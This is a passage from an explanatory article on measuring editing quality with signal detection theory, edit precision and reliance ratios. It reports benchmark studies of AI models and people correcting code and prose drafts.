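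A scorer who uses the narrower definition has to judge whether a rewording is harmless. Changing "found no effect" to "showed that the drug does not work" turns a failure to find an effect into proof that there is none, even though it looks like a change of style. When reviewers disagree, the scorer can divide the edit between the two counts, using a weighting method that Chodorow and colleagues describe for disputed grammar errors. If one reviewer in five considers a rewording harmful, the scorer adds 0.2 to the false alarms and 0.8 to the unneeded edits.

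Researchers also disagree about how heavily to penalise changes to correct text. Felice and Briscoe give a false positive twice the weight of a missed error. Ye and colleagues combine four scores, giving over-correction 5% of the weight when they score all the sentences together and 20% when they score each sentence and take the average. The two papers' weights aren't directly comparable because they use different denominators, but they reflect different priorities.

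### Several valid fixes for one error

Comparing an edit with a single reference is unfair when an error has several good corrections. The *Precise Debugging Benchmark* solves this for code by testing whether each correction works. It handles each planted bug as follows:

1. Software pairs the bug with the editor's closest change. The change may cover the same lines, sit between the same neighbouring lines or make the same edit elsewhere in the program.
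2. The software takes a copy of the program in which every other planted bug has its reference correction, and inserts the editor's change for this bug.
3. It runs the program's tests. If they pass, the editor fixed the bug, even if the new code looks nothing like the reference.
4. It then tries smaller parts of the change to find the shortest unbroken run of lines that still passes. Any other lines in the change were unnecessary.

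Correcting the other bugs before the test lets the editor get credit for each fix separately. Otherwise, a program with two bugs would fail if the editor had fixed only one.

Let *k* be the number of planted bugs and *L* the number of lines the editor changed. For each bug *i*, *pᵢ* is 1 if the editor's change passes the tests and 0 if it fails, *nᵢ* is the number of lines the change needed, and *eᵢ* is the length of the reference correction. The two scores are:

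- Recall = (sum of all *pᵢ*) ÷ *k*
- Precision = (sum of all *pᵢ* × the smaller of *nᵢ* and *eᵢ* + ε) ÷ *L*

Recall is the hit rate counted in bugs, and precision is edit precision measured in lines. The tolerance, ε, lets a valid correction be a little longer than the reference without losing credit. The researchers set it at two lines for one-line bugs and one line for longer ones.

For example, an editor changes eight lines in a program with three one-line bugs. The change for the first bug works and needs one line. The change for the second also works but solves the problem differently and needs two lines. The change for the third fails. Recall is 2 out of 3, or 67%. Precision is (1 + 2) ÷ 8, or 37.5%, because the other five lines did not help fix a bug.

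The benchmark shows how much a simple pass rate can hide. These are the results for two AI models from 2025, both instructed to change as little as possible:

| Model | Programs that passed all their tests | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 76.1% | 71.7% | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 81.4% | 71.8% |

GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce working programs at almost the same rate, but well over half of the lines GPT-5.1-Codex changed were not credited as part of a fix, compared with just over a quarter for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Later models show a similar difference in precision. On a second set of programs with longer bugs, GPT-5.5 passed the tests in 84.3% of cases with 60.9% precision, while Claude Opus 4.7 passed in 75.8% with 77.8% precision.

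The researchers inspected repairs that passed the tests and fixed every planted bug but had imperfect precision. The model had also changed correct code in 66.8% of them, written a longer fix than necessary in 13.7%, added redundant safety checks in 9.8%, and rewritten the whole program in 7.8%. Experienced programmers also rated how well targeted the repairs were, and their ratings agreed fairly closely with the precision scores (a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement).

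Recall is less reliable when an editor rewrites heavily, because the software may fail to pair a bug with its fix. GPT-5.1-Codex's recall is lower than its pass rate, even though a program that passes all its tests should have no planted bugs left. In 70% of the inspected repairs that passed with imperfect recall, the code worked properly but the model had rearranged it too much for the software to match. A scorer can check such cases by running the whole program as well as testing each fix.

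Instructions also affect the number of unneeded edits. When the models could debug freely, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 percentage points and GPT-5.1-Codex's fell below 20%. Human editors will probably also change more if asked to "improve" a draft than if asked to correct its errors. Counts of unneeded edits are therefore comparable only between editors who received the same instructions.

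The substitution test can be adapted for prose by replacing the automatic tests with a careful reader. For example, a draft might say that a drug reduced deaths, although deaths fell equally in the untreated group. One editor might write that the drug made no difference to deaths, and another that deaths fell equally in both groups. The scorer puts each correction into an otherwise corrected draft, so that other errors can't influence the verdict, and asks the reader whether the passage is accurate. The reader still has to check each editor's complete edited draft for new errors, because the substitution test covers only one correction at a time.

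### Drafts with no errors

A scorer can measure false alarms directly by giving editors a draft with no errors. Such a draft allows no hits or misses, so every change to it is either unneeded or harmful.

Kai and colleagues did this with AI systems, counting the edits per 100 Chinese characters. Error-free text should receive no edits. The reference corrections for text with both language and factual errors contain 0.72 edits per 100 characters.

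| System | Edits on text with both kinds of error | Edits on error-free text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, language first and then facts | 1.29 | 1.15 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, language and facts together | 0.94 | 1.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, working as an agent | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| GLM-4.7, working as an agent | 0.55 | 0.15 |

In the first two arrangements, DeepSeek-V3.2 corrected the text using search results. When it handled language and facts together, it made more edits on the error-free text than on the text with errors. Paragraphs in the full dataset average 466 characters, so a rate of 1.15 would mean about five edits in a typical error-free paragraph. The agents did much better. They had to list the problems they planned to fix before changing anything, and Kai and colleagues think this step removed many changes that were only matters of taste.

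The models often justified unnecessary changes by calling the new wording "more formal" or "more standard". That suggests many of the edits were harmless, but the edit rate doesn't separate them from harmful ones. A scorer who tests human editors on error-free drafts should still check whether each changed claim is correct.

The drafts also need careful checking beforehand. Kai and colleagues ran three commercial proofreading tools on a separate collection of published professional writing and confirmed an average of about 4 errors per 10,000 characters for each tool. GLM-4.7's rate of 0.15 equals 15 edits per 10,000 characters, so about 4 leftover errors per 10,000 characters could account for a noticeable part of that rate, but would make little difference to a rate of 1.15. Kai and colleagues proofread their test material further, which should have removed some of these errors.

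Error-free drafts work best when editors receive them among ordinary ones without knowing which are which. Kai and colleagues concluded that models asked to correct errors look for something to change even when the text has none. People whose editing is being tested may well do the same, especially if every earlier draft contained mistakes.

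## Computing sensitivity, criterion and the cost of errors

Editor B caught 80% of the wrong claims in the 20-claim draft and Editor A caught 60%, but B also spoiled 33% of the correct claims and A only 7%. B may be worse than A at telling wrong claims from correct ones, or may be just as good but more willing to make changes. Signal detection theory distinguishes these explanations by converting the hit rate and the false-alarm rate into sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c).

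### Two overlapping curves

The theory assumes that the editor finds each claim suspicious to some degree. Wrong claims seem more suspicious on average, but some errors look ordinary and some true statements look odd. On a graph with suspicion along the bottom, the correct claims form one bell curve and the wrong claims form an overlapping one further to the right. The editor changes every claim above a certain level of suspicion.

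The formulas use z to turn a proportion into a position on a bell curve. z(*p*) is the point with a proportion *p* of the curve below it, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Half of the curve lies below the centre, so z(0.5) = 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(0.84) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(0.16) is about −1. In a spreadsheet the function is NORMSINV.

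*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard formulas, which follow from the picture in a few steps. H is the hit rate and FA is the false-alarm rate.

1. Put the centre of the curve for correct claims at 0 and the centre of the curve for wrong claims at d′. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. Let *k* be the level of suspicion above which the editor changes a claim.
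2. The false-alarm rate is the share of the correct curve above *k*, so *k* = −z(FA).
3. The hit rate is the share of the wrong curve above *k*. The centre of that curve is d′ − *k* above the cut-off, so z(H) = d′ − *k*.
4. Putting the second step into the third gives **d′ = z(H) − z(FA)**.
5. The criterion is the distance from the midpoint between the curves, d′/2, to the cut-off. So c = *k* − d′/2, which works out as **c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]**.

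A d′ of 0 means the editor can't tell wrong claims from correct ones. A c of 0 means the editor has no bias toward changing or leaving claims. A positive c means a bias toward leaving them, and a negative c means a bias toward changing them.

Problems with d′ and c need different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov describe jury research in which instructions about reasonable doubt changed how willing people were to convict, but not how well they told guilty defendants from innocent ones. They also describe factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion changes. Telling an editor to be more careful may likewise change only c, while access to the source documents should raise d′.

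Peh and colleagues apply these formulas directly to corrected AI drafts. Their November 2026 paper reports no results from human candidates. They asked an AI model to play candidates with various faults, including one who checks too much, but the model mostly behaved sensibly anyway. To pass a checking task in their test, a candidate must catch the errors and leave the correct content alone. The test doesn't grade people by d′.

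### The correction for perfect rates

The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1. An editor who fixes all five errors in a draft has a hit rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. This happens often when drafts contain only a few errors.

The usual solution is the log-linear correction. The scorer adds 0.5 to both the number of hits and the number of false alarms, and 1 to both the number of wrong units and the number of correct units. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects on estimated values*, tested it against an older rule that adjusts only rates of 0 and 1. He simulated experiments of 20 to 400 trials, with 10,000 runs for each combination of settings, and compared the average estimate of d′ with the true value. The log-linear average was usually closer and always too low, while the older rule's average could be too high or too low. With a true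 d′ of 3, a strict criterion and 100 trials, the older rule gave an average of 3.12 and the log-linear correction 2.98.

The log-linear correction applies to every editor, including those whose rates were usable already. For the 20-claim draft it gives:

| | Editor A | Editor B |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected hit rate | 3.5 ÷ 6 = 0.583 | 4.5 ÷ 6 = 0.750 |
| Corrected false-alarm rate | 1.5 ÷ 16 = 0.094 | 5.5 ÷ 16 = 0.344 |
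| z(H) | 0.210 | 0.674 |
| z(FA) | −1.318 | −0.402 |
| d′ | 1.53 | 1.08 |
| c | 0.55 | −0.14 |

So both explanations are partly true. A is better than B at telling wrong claims from correct ones, and B is much more willing to make changes.

To make d′ easier to interpret, a formula can convert it into how often an editor would correctly pick the wrong claim when shown one wrong claim and one correct claim. With a d′ of 1.53, A would choose correctly about 86% of the time, while B would do so about 78% of the time.

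The 0.45 gap in d′ could easily be due to chance, because each d′ in the table has a standard error of about 0.7 by the usual approximation. Each editor would have to correct about 20 drafts like this one before a gap of that size was twice its standard error. Peh and colleagues also advise estimating sensitivity from several tasks.

The definition of a false alarm can matter more than the difference between the editors. If the scorer counts A's four harmless rewordings as false alarms, A's d′ falls from 1.53 to 0.61, well below B's.

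When a draft has many more correct units than wrong ones, the correction also gives a positive d′ to an editor who changes nothing. An editor who returns the 20-claim draft untouched gets a corrected hit rate of 0.5 ÷ 6 and a corrected false-alarm rate of 0.5 ÷ 16. These give a d′ of 0.48, although the editor has shown no ability to tell wrong claims from correct ones. A longer draft with 50 wrong claims and 150 correct ones still gives 0.38. Stanislaw and Todorov note that most researchers assume a d′ of 0 when both rates are 0 or both are 1, and a scorer should do the same for editors who change nothing. Scorers should also be suspicious of low positive scores from editors who change very little.

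### How much evidence an editor should need

A criterion is good or bad only in relation to the draft and to what mistakes cost. Suppose an editor thinks a claim has a probability *p* of being wrong. Changing it brings the value of a hit if the claim is wrong and the cost of a false alarm if it is correct. Leaving it brings the cost of a miss if it is wrong and the value of a correct rejection if it is correct. Changing the claim is the better choice when

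*p* × (value of hit + cost of miss) > (1 − *p*) × (value of correct rejection + cost of false alarm)

The probability *p* depends on two things: how common errors are in the draft, and how suspicious this claim looks. The second is a likelihood ratio, which compares how often wrong claims look this suspicious with how often correct ones do. On the graph it is the height of the wrong curve divided by the height of the correct curve. Separating the two gives the threshold that Peh and colleagues use:

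**β\* = [P(correct) ÷ P(wrong)] × [(value of correct rejection + cost of false alarm) ÷ (value of hit + cost of miss)]**

The editor should change a claim only if its likelihood ratio is above β\*. The 20-claim draft has three correct claims for every wrong one. If the stakes are equal, the second bracket is 1 and β\* is 3.

To compare β\* with an editor's actual criterion, the scorer has to convert β\* to the scale of c. At a distance c from the midpoint, the ratio of the two curves' heights is e^(c × d′). Setting this equal to β\* gives a best criterion of ln β\* ÷ d′. *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* (Maniscalco, Charles and Peters, 2024) gives the same result for someone who wants to make as few mistakes as possible. The natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10, so the best c is 0.72 for A and 1.02 for B, who should be stricter because B's suspicions are less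 reliable.

A's criterion of 0.55 is close to the best one, and moving it there would only reduce the wrong claims left in each draft from about 3.5 to 3.4. A can improve much further only by getting better at recognising errors. B's criterion is −0.14, far below its best value of 1.02. The model predicts about 6.4 wrong claims in B's final version at the current criterion, which is more than the five in the untouched draft, and 4.3 at the best one. B could therefore become a useful editor just by making fewer changes, without getting any better at recognising errors.

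Misses and false alarms are often not equally serious. A wrong dose left in a leaflet may do far more harm than a correct dose that an editor needlessly checks and removes. The next table shows how the best criterion falls as misses become more serious.

| Stakes for a wrong unit, relative to a correct one | β\* | Best c for A | Best c for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3 | 0.72 | 1.02 |
| 3 times as high | 1 | 0 | 0 |
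| 5 times as high | 0.6 | −0.33 | −0.47 |

B's actual criterion would be about right if the stakes for wrong units were 3.5 times as high. Even then, A's final version would be better than B's, because A is more sensitive. If only misses and false alarms are penalized, B's version is better when the penalty for a miss is more than four times the penalty for a false alarm.

Maniscalco and colleagues warn against calling any criterion optimal without saying what it is optimal for. This matters particularly in editing, because a single draft may contain both a dose and an aside about a hospital's history. A sensible editor would need much less evidence to question the dose than to rewrite the aside, so a single c for the whole draft averages two different criteria.

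The formula also assumes that changing a wrong claim corrects it. If an editor successfully corrects only 75% of the wrong claims they change, β\* rises from 3 to 4, provided a failed correction does no more harm than the original error. Editors who can't look up the right answer should therefore leave more of the claims they doubt unchanged, or refer them to someone who can.

Peh and colleagues describe over-reliance as a criterion that is "too lenient", presumably meaning lenient towards the AI. But in signal detection research, a lenient criterion is normally a low one, at which people say "yes" readily, whereas an editor who relies too much on the AI has a c that is too high.

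### Rare errors

As AI drafts improve, β\* rises, because there are more correct units for each wrong one. The effect on a good editor is surprisingly large. This table applies the formula to an editor with A's sensitivity, with equal stakes:

| Share of claims that are wrong | β\* | Best c | Hit rate at the best c | False-alarm rate at the best c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 0.72 | 52% | 7% |
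| 10% | 9 | 1.44 | 25% | 1.4% |
| 5% | 19 | 1.93 | 12% | 0.4% |
| 2% | 49 | 2.55 | 4% | 0.05% |

When one claim in 50 is wrong, this editor does best by leaving nearly everything alone. An editor with a d′ of 3 would still catch 58% of the errors at that rate. Good drafts therefore need editors with better sources and more knowledge, because willingness to make changes does more harm than good. A low hit rate on such drafts doesn't prove that an editor is careless, unless misses are much worse than false alarms.

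People do shift their criterion in this direction. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed experiments in which students judged whether images of white blood cells showed cancerous cells. The students knew what share of the images were cancerous. As that share rose, they missed fewer cancerous cells and raised more false alarms. When only 10% of the images were cancerous, they missed 51.1% of them.

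When Epping and colleagues took the majority verdict of seven students on each image, the miss rate in the 10% condition went up. If each person is more likely than not to miss a target, a majority is even more likely to miss it. The same could happen to a scorer who labels a draft by agreement among independent editors, because a rare error that most of them overlook becomes a "correct" unit in the answer key.

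Epping and colleagues also tested a way to shift the criterion back. They recruited 290 participants for contests on DiagnosUs, an app where people label medical images for prizes. Participants got immediate feedback on one third of the images, which had known answers. The share of cancerous images in this feedback set was 20% for some participants and 50% for others, while in the remaining images it was 20% for everyone. On those remaining images, the 50% group missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms, so its errors were more evenly split between misses and false alarms.

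The paper gives miss and false-alarm rates for this experiment instead of d′ and c, but a lower criterion would produce the same pattern of fewer misses and more false alarms. Judging images of cells also differs greatly from editing prose. Still, the result suggests that practice drafts full of errors would make editors more willing to change claims, so they would spoil more correct ones. A criterion measured on a test where 25% of the claims are wrong may therefore not apply to work where 2% are. The scorer should report the share of wrong units beside every value of c.

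A shift in criterion is hard to recognise in editors who almost never make false alarms, meaning changes to text that was already correct. In *Beyond detection rate*, Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) discuss why people watching for rare events detect fewer of them over time. Lower sensitivity would reduce hits and increase false alarms, while a stricter criterion would reduce both. If there were no false alarms to begin with, they can't fall, and the two causes look the same.

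Suppose an editor fixes four of five errors in a morning draft and two of five in an afternoon draft, with no false alarms among 15 correct claims either time. The corrected d′ falls from 2.54 to 1.65, but these data can't show whether the editor lost sensitivity or only became stricter. If the editor had only become stricter, the false-alarm rate would have fallen from about 3% to 0.3%, and 15 claims are far too few to detect that change. A scorer needs many more correct units to tell the two apart, preferably including true statements that look wrong.

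### How the screen can shift the criterion

The way an AI system presents its output can also change c. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 members of the public solved online puzzles by judging whether a certain theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some got no help. Some saw a recommendation from an AI model that was right 70% of the time, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring alternatives. Others could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but saw no recommendation.

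With no help, participants had an average c of about 1.16, which means they needed strong evidence before saying a theme was present. All three groups that saw a recommendation needed less evidence, with c lower by 0.19 for the plain recommendation, 0.34 with an explanation and 0.21 with the tools. The group without a recommendation did not differ significantly from those who had no help. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, so comparing accuracy alone would not have shown the change in c.

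A hit in this experiment was finding a theme, whereas in editing it is correcting an AI error. The study therefore can't show whether a recommendation makes people more or less ready to change an AI draft. Each participant also judged only ten puzzles in training and ten in the test, too few to estimate d′ precisely, so the study could have missed a real difference in sensitivity. It is still a warning that two versions of an editing screen can produce equal accuracy with different kinds of mistakes.

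Designers can also shift the criterion deliberately. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, radiologists once disagreed about the same X-rays partly because their criteria differed. Instructors then had them look through all the images with a low criterion and re-examine the suspicious ones with a high one. An editor could similarly mark everything doubtful on a first reading, then reread and change only what the sources contradict.

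### Where editing doesn't fit the model

The outcome table counts a claim the editor leaves alone as a decision to keep it, whether the editor checked the claim or never read it. A listening experiment avoids this ambiguity because the participant answers "yes" or "no" after every burst of noise.

Suppose a draft has 40 claims, ten of them wrong. An editor works through the first half exactly as A did, with three hits out of five and one false alarm out of 15, then runs out of time. Scoring only the half they read gives a d′ of 1.53 and a c of 0.55, while scoring the whole draft gives a d′ of 1.19 and a c of 1.07. Running out of time then looks like both poorer judgement and greater reluctance to edit. Logs can help, but they only record which passages the editor opened. A test can also ask for a verdict on every claim, which fits the model much better but makes people look at claims they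 would normally skip.

The model also treats each decision as independent, but an editor's mistakes often share a cause. B's five false alarms might all come from reading the wrong column of a table and "correcting" five figures to match. Peh and colleagues note that test questions about the same material are better treated as a single unit, called a testlet. If the scorer groups those five figures, B has one false alarm among 11 correct units, and d′ rises from 1.08 to 1.82, above A's. The grouped score is better for assessing B's judgement, but the ungrouped score is better for assessing the final text, because its readers still get five wrong figures.

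Easy correct units cause the opposite problem. If a splitter adds 85 trivial claims that no editor would change, A's d′ rises from 1.53 to 2.38 and B's from 1.08 to 2.28. Both editors now look excellent and nearly equal, although their editing hasn't changed. The formula assumes one bell curve for all correct units, but these units fall into two groups, and only the harder group tests the editor.

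The formulas assume that the two curves are equally wide. Wrong claims may well vary more than correct ones, since some errors are obvious and others can't be detected without the sources. If so, d′ depends on the criterion, and an editor who becomes stricter will seem to become more sensitive. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that yes-or-no decisions aren't enough to test whether the widths are equal; the test requires ratings.

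Editors could rate each claim from 1 (certainly right) to 6 (certainly wrong). The scorer first counts only ratings of 6 as "yes", then ratings of 5 and above, and so on, which gives five pairs of hit and false-alarm rates. Plotting the hit rates against the false-alarm rates gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If the scorer plots z(H) against z(FA) instead, the slope of the line is the width of the correct curve divided by the width of the wrong one, so a slope of 1 means the two widths are equal.

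Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, reports that the slope is typically about 0.80 when people judge whether they have seen something before. In his own tests of how well three language models' confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones, it was below 1 in all 42 conditions. The standard measure of sensitivity that allows for a slope *s* is d_a:

d_a = √(2 ÷ (1 + *s*²)) × [z(H) − *s* × z(FA)]

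With a slope of 0.8, A would score 1.40 and B 1.10. The ranking is unchanged, but the gap narrows from 0.45 to 0.30. Nobody knows the right slope for people editing AI drafts, so it helps to check whether a ranking holds at several plausible values.

### Precision, recall and F0.5

Researchers in grammar correction usually avoid correct rejections altogether. They report recall (the hit rate) and edit precision. F0.5 combines the two and gives precision more weight:

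F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)

| | A | A with four harmless rewordings | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Edit precision | 75% | 38% | 44% |
| F0.5 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.49 |

None of these numbers changes when a splitter adds 85 trivial claims, because correct claims that nobody touched don't enter the calculation. F0.5 is therefore the better choice when annotators have marked only the errors, or when most of the correct text is too easy to test anyone. It also suits organisations that have to review every change, since each unneeded edit lowers edit precision.

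F0.5 depends heavily on how many errors the draft contains. If A keeps the same hit rate and false-alarm rate on a draft with 5 wrong claims and 95 correct ones, edit precision falls from 75% to 32% and F0.5 from 0.71 to 0.35, while A's d′ and c would stay about the same. F0.5 is therefore a fair way to compare editors who worked on the same draft, but it is misleading for tracking one editor while the AI system improves. It also can't show whether a low score comes from poor judgement or a badly placed criterion, and it is useless on an error-free draft because recall needs errors to measure.

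### Free-response analysis

Radiologists have a similar problem counting correct units. A scan may contain several tumours or none, and there is no natural number of healthy places where a radiologist could have raised a false alarm. In free-response ROC analysis, which the physicist Dev Chakraborty did much to develop, the radiologist marks each suspicious place and rates how suspicious it is. A mark close enough to a real tumour is a hit, and any other mark is a false alarm. The curve plots the share of tumours found against the average number of false alarms per image.

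An editor's changes can serve as the marks. Editor A found 60% of the errors with one false alarm per draft, and Editor B found 80% with five. Counting false alarms per draft avoids having to decide how many correct units the draft contains, which is a great advantage when errors can occur anywhere in a long text. The count can also include false statements that the editor adds, which an ordinary false-alarm rate cannot include.

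However, one pair of numbers per editor gives only a single point, and drawing a curve requires the editor to rate each change. One common version of the analysis also needs some error-free cases. It estimates how often the editor rates a real error higher than anything in an error-free case. An error that the editor doesn't mark gets the lowest rating whether or not the editor read that passage, so this method can't identify unread text either. The method works best for long prose with marked spans. For a short, fixed list of claims, d′ is simpler and uses the correct claims that the editor left alone.

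### Mixed-effects models

When several editors correct the same drafts, the scorer can estimate everything at once instead of calculating a separate d′ for each person. *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* (2009) recommends this approach and provides software for it. The basic model is a regression that predicts whether an editor will change a unit:

z(probability of a change) = −c + d′ × *x*

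The variable *x* is ½ for a wrong unit and −½ for a correct one. The formula gives d′/2 − c, which is z(H), for a wrong unit and −d′/2 − c, which is z(FA), for a correct unit, so the regression estimates the same d′ and c as before. "Change" has to mean what it means in the outcome table, so a failed correction doesn't count as a change, and neither does a harmless rewording if the scorer uses the narrower definition of a false alarm.

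A mixed-effects model adds terms for how editors, drafts and individual units differ from the average. If every editor leaves a trivial claim alone, the model can attribute that to the claim, so it raises the editors' scores less. The model can also account for claims that depend on the same table if the scorer records which claims belong together. It moves estimates for editors with little data toward the average, so a perfect hit rate no longer produces an infinite score and the log-linear correction is usually unnecessary.

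The model needs many editors and many units. With two editors and one 20-claim draft, it can't separate the effect of a difficult claim from that of a careless editor, so the simple formulas are the only realistic option. The model also can't correct wrong labels or distinguish unread claims from approved ones. For a study with dozens of editors working on shared drafts, though, it is the best of these methods, and it estimates sensitivity and criterion with a margin of error for each.

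## Combining unit scores into a measure of reliance

To compare drafts, editors or whole workflows, the scorer has to combine the results for individual units, and different ways of combining them can give very different answers.

### Pooling and averaging

Suppose an editor receives two drafts. The first has one error, which the editor fixes. The second has nine errors, and the editor fixes three.

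- Pooling adds up the counts before dividing. The editor fixed 4 errors out of 10, so the hit rate is 0.40.
- Averaging calculates a hit rate for each draft first. The rates are 1 and 0.33, so the average is 0.67.

The pooled rate is the number of errors the editor fixed across all drafts, divided by the total number of errors. It suits an organisation that wants to know how many errors get through to readers. The average shows how thoroughly the editor cleans up a typical draft, which matters more if each draft goes to a different client. But it gives the one error in the first draft as much weight as all nine in the second, so a few drafts with one or two errors can change it a lot. A large gap between the two rates is worth investigating. In this case the editor did worse on the draft with more errors, perhaps because time ran out.

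A draft with no errors has no hit rate. Scoring it as 0 would penalise the editor for having nothing to fix, and a score of 1 would reward an editor who did nothing. The scorer should leave such drafts out of the average hit rate but include them in the false-alarm rate.

The same choice between pooling and averaging arises with several editors. Pooling gives more weight to editors who handle more errors, which is right for estimating how many errors a workflow lets through. Averaging the editors' individual rates describes a typical editor. Neither method ranks editors fairly if they worked on different drafts, because some may have had harder errors to find.

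### Three scores for a whole draft

The simplest single score for a draft is net repair:

Net repair = (errors fixed − correct units spoiled) ÷ errors in the draft

Editor A fixed three of the five wrong claims and spoiled one correct claim, which gives (3 − 1) ÷ 5 = 0.4. Editor B fixed four and spoiled five, which gives (4 − 5) ÷ 5 = −0.2. A score of 1 means the final version has no errors, and 0 means it has as many as the draft had. The score has no fixed lower limit. An editor who fixed nothing and spoiled all 15 correct claims would score −3. One result like that can dominate an average, so it is safer to pool net repair across drafts. For an error-free draft, the scorer can only report the number of units spoiled.

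Some documents are useful only if they contain no errors. If A has a 60% chance of fixing each error, and the errors are independent, its chance of fixing all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. A also has a 14 in 15 chance of leaving each of the 15 correct claims unspoiled, so its chance of producing an error-free document is 0.6⁵ × (14/15)¹⁵, or about 3%. B has a 33% chance of fixing all five errors, but less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so without spoiling a correct claim.

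The result depends heavily on the independence assumption. Suppose A is alert for half of the drafts and fixes 90% of the errors in them, but is tired for the other half and fixes 30%. The overall hit rate is still 60%, but the chance of fixing all five errors in a draft rises from 8% to 30%, because the fixes are concentrated in the same drafts. With enough drafts, counting those that came back error-free is better than assuming independence.

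The third score adds up the penalties for all mistakes. If a miss and a false alarm each add 1 point, A's version scores 3 and B's scores 6. If a miss adds 5 points and a false alarm still adds 1, A's scores 11 and B's scores 10. The scorer can also weight each unit by severity, so that a wrong dose adds more points than a wrong page number.

| | Editor A | Editor B | Untouched draft |
|---|---|---|---|
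| Net repair | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Chance of fixing all five errors | 8% | 33% | 0 |
| Chance of a draft with no errors left | 3% | Under 0.1% | 0 |
| Cost if all mistakes cost 1 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Cost if a miss costs 5 | 11 | 10 | 25 |

Adding up unit scores lets an editor make up for one dangerous mistake with many small corrections. Peh and colleagues prevent this in their test by capping a task's result below the basic level if the work contains a mistake that would mislead the recipient or harm the organisation, however good the rest is. To keep the list of such mistakes from growing arbitrarily, they include only those that a competent person working without AI would almost never make.

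### The standard reliance ratios

Research on AI advice has its own pair of scores. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) defined them for experiments in which people answer a question, see the AI's answer and then answer again.

| Ratio | Cases it counts as successes | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | The person switched to the AI's right answer | All cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right |
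| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | The person kept their own right answer | All cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong |

Both ratios run from 0 to 1. A low RAIR indicates under-reliance, and a low RSR indicates over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person's first answer matched the AI's. If the person keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI or on themselves. If both were wrong at first and the person then finds the right answer, Schemmer and colleagues regard that as collaboration, which their ratios don't measure.

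Reporting both ratios is important because a change that improves one may worsen the other. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave 400 people a language model's answers to logic questions and to puzzles about the number of beans in a jar. Some saw a warning to check the answer, some saw the model's uncertain words highlighted, and some got guidance without a direct answer. These interventions could reduce over-reliance significantly, but they generally also made people less willing to follow good advice. Only the warning improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions.

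In draft editing, the nearest equivalent to RAIR is the share of correct units the editor keeps correct, and the nearest to RSR is the hit rate. For A, these are 14 out of 15 (93%) and 3 out of 5 (60%). But a draft doesn't record what the editor would have written without it, and that can make a large difference.

Suppose someone had asked A about all 20 facts before showing A the draft. Of the 15 facts the AI got right, A answers nine correctly and six incorrectly. A then keeps the AI's claims on all nine and on five of the six. The nine don't count towards RAIR because A already agreed with the AI, so A's RAIR is 5 out of 6, or 83%. Of the five facts the AI got wrong, A answers two correctly. A corrects both in the draft and corrects a third after looking it up. A's RSR is 2 out of 2, or 100%, although the hit rate is only 60%. A had no right answer to abandon on the two remaining errors,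 so they are failures of knowledge or checking.

Questioning editors before they see the draft could give a scorer their first answers, but it would also show them which facts matter, so they would probably read those passages more carefully than usual. For most drafts it is better to report the hit rate and the share of correct units kept, without calling them RSR and RAIR. These two measures fit what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view of reliance, which ignores the person's first answer. Even studies that record first answers use different names for the same result. When someone abandons a wrong answer for the AI's right one, Schemmer and colleagues call it correct AI reliance, while other researchers call it "beneficial over-reliance".

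### Scoring the steps and the final decision

*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) compared scores for parts of a task with scores for the whole. In the experiment, 233 people each checked ten claims with the help of an AI system. The system divided each claim into three smaller facts, found documents about each fact, and combined its verdicts on the facts into a verdict on the claim. Its final verdict was right for seven of the ten claims.

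Everyone gave a verdict on each whole claim, either before or after working through its parts, and could change it after seeing the AI's advice. There were four groups:

- The first group judged each claim in one step and then saw only the AI's final verdict.
- The second also judged it in one step, but then saw the AI's verdicts on the three smaller facts as well.
- The third judged the three facts separately before seeing any of the AI's verdicts.
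- The fourth did the same and also rated how useful each document was.

| | One step | One step, AI's parts shown | Judged the parts first | Judged the parts and rated documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 71% | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| RAIR | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| RSR | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Dividing the task did not improve the final decisions. He et al. suggest that doing so helps when the AI's advice is wrong, but their results for the three misleading claims are mixed. The group that judged the parts did better than the one-step group on one claim (26% against 9%) and worse on another (15% against 33%), and both groups were right about 34% of the time across all three. The difference was clearer for people who saw the AI's verdicts on the parts without judging them first, who were right only 24% of the time.

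He and colleagues also scored the judgements of individual parts in the two groups that made them. They averaged each person's accuracy within a claim and then across claims. Every claim had three parts, so pooling all the judgements would have given the same result. People judged 73% of the parts correctly on average, and those who did better on the parts also tended to do better on the final decisions, with a rank correlation of 0.48. The correlation with RAIR was weaker, at 0.27, and the correlation with RSR, at 0.09, was too small to distinguish from chance.

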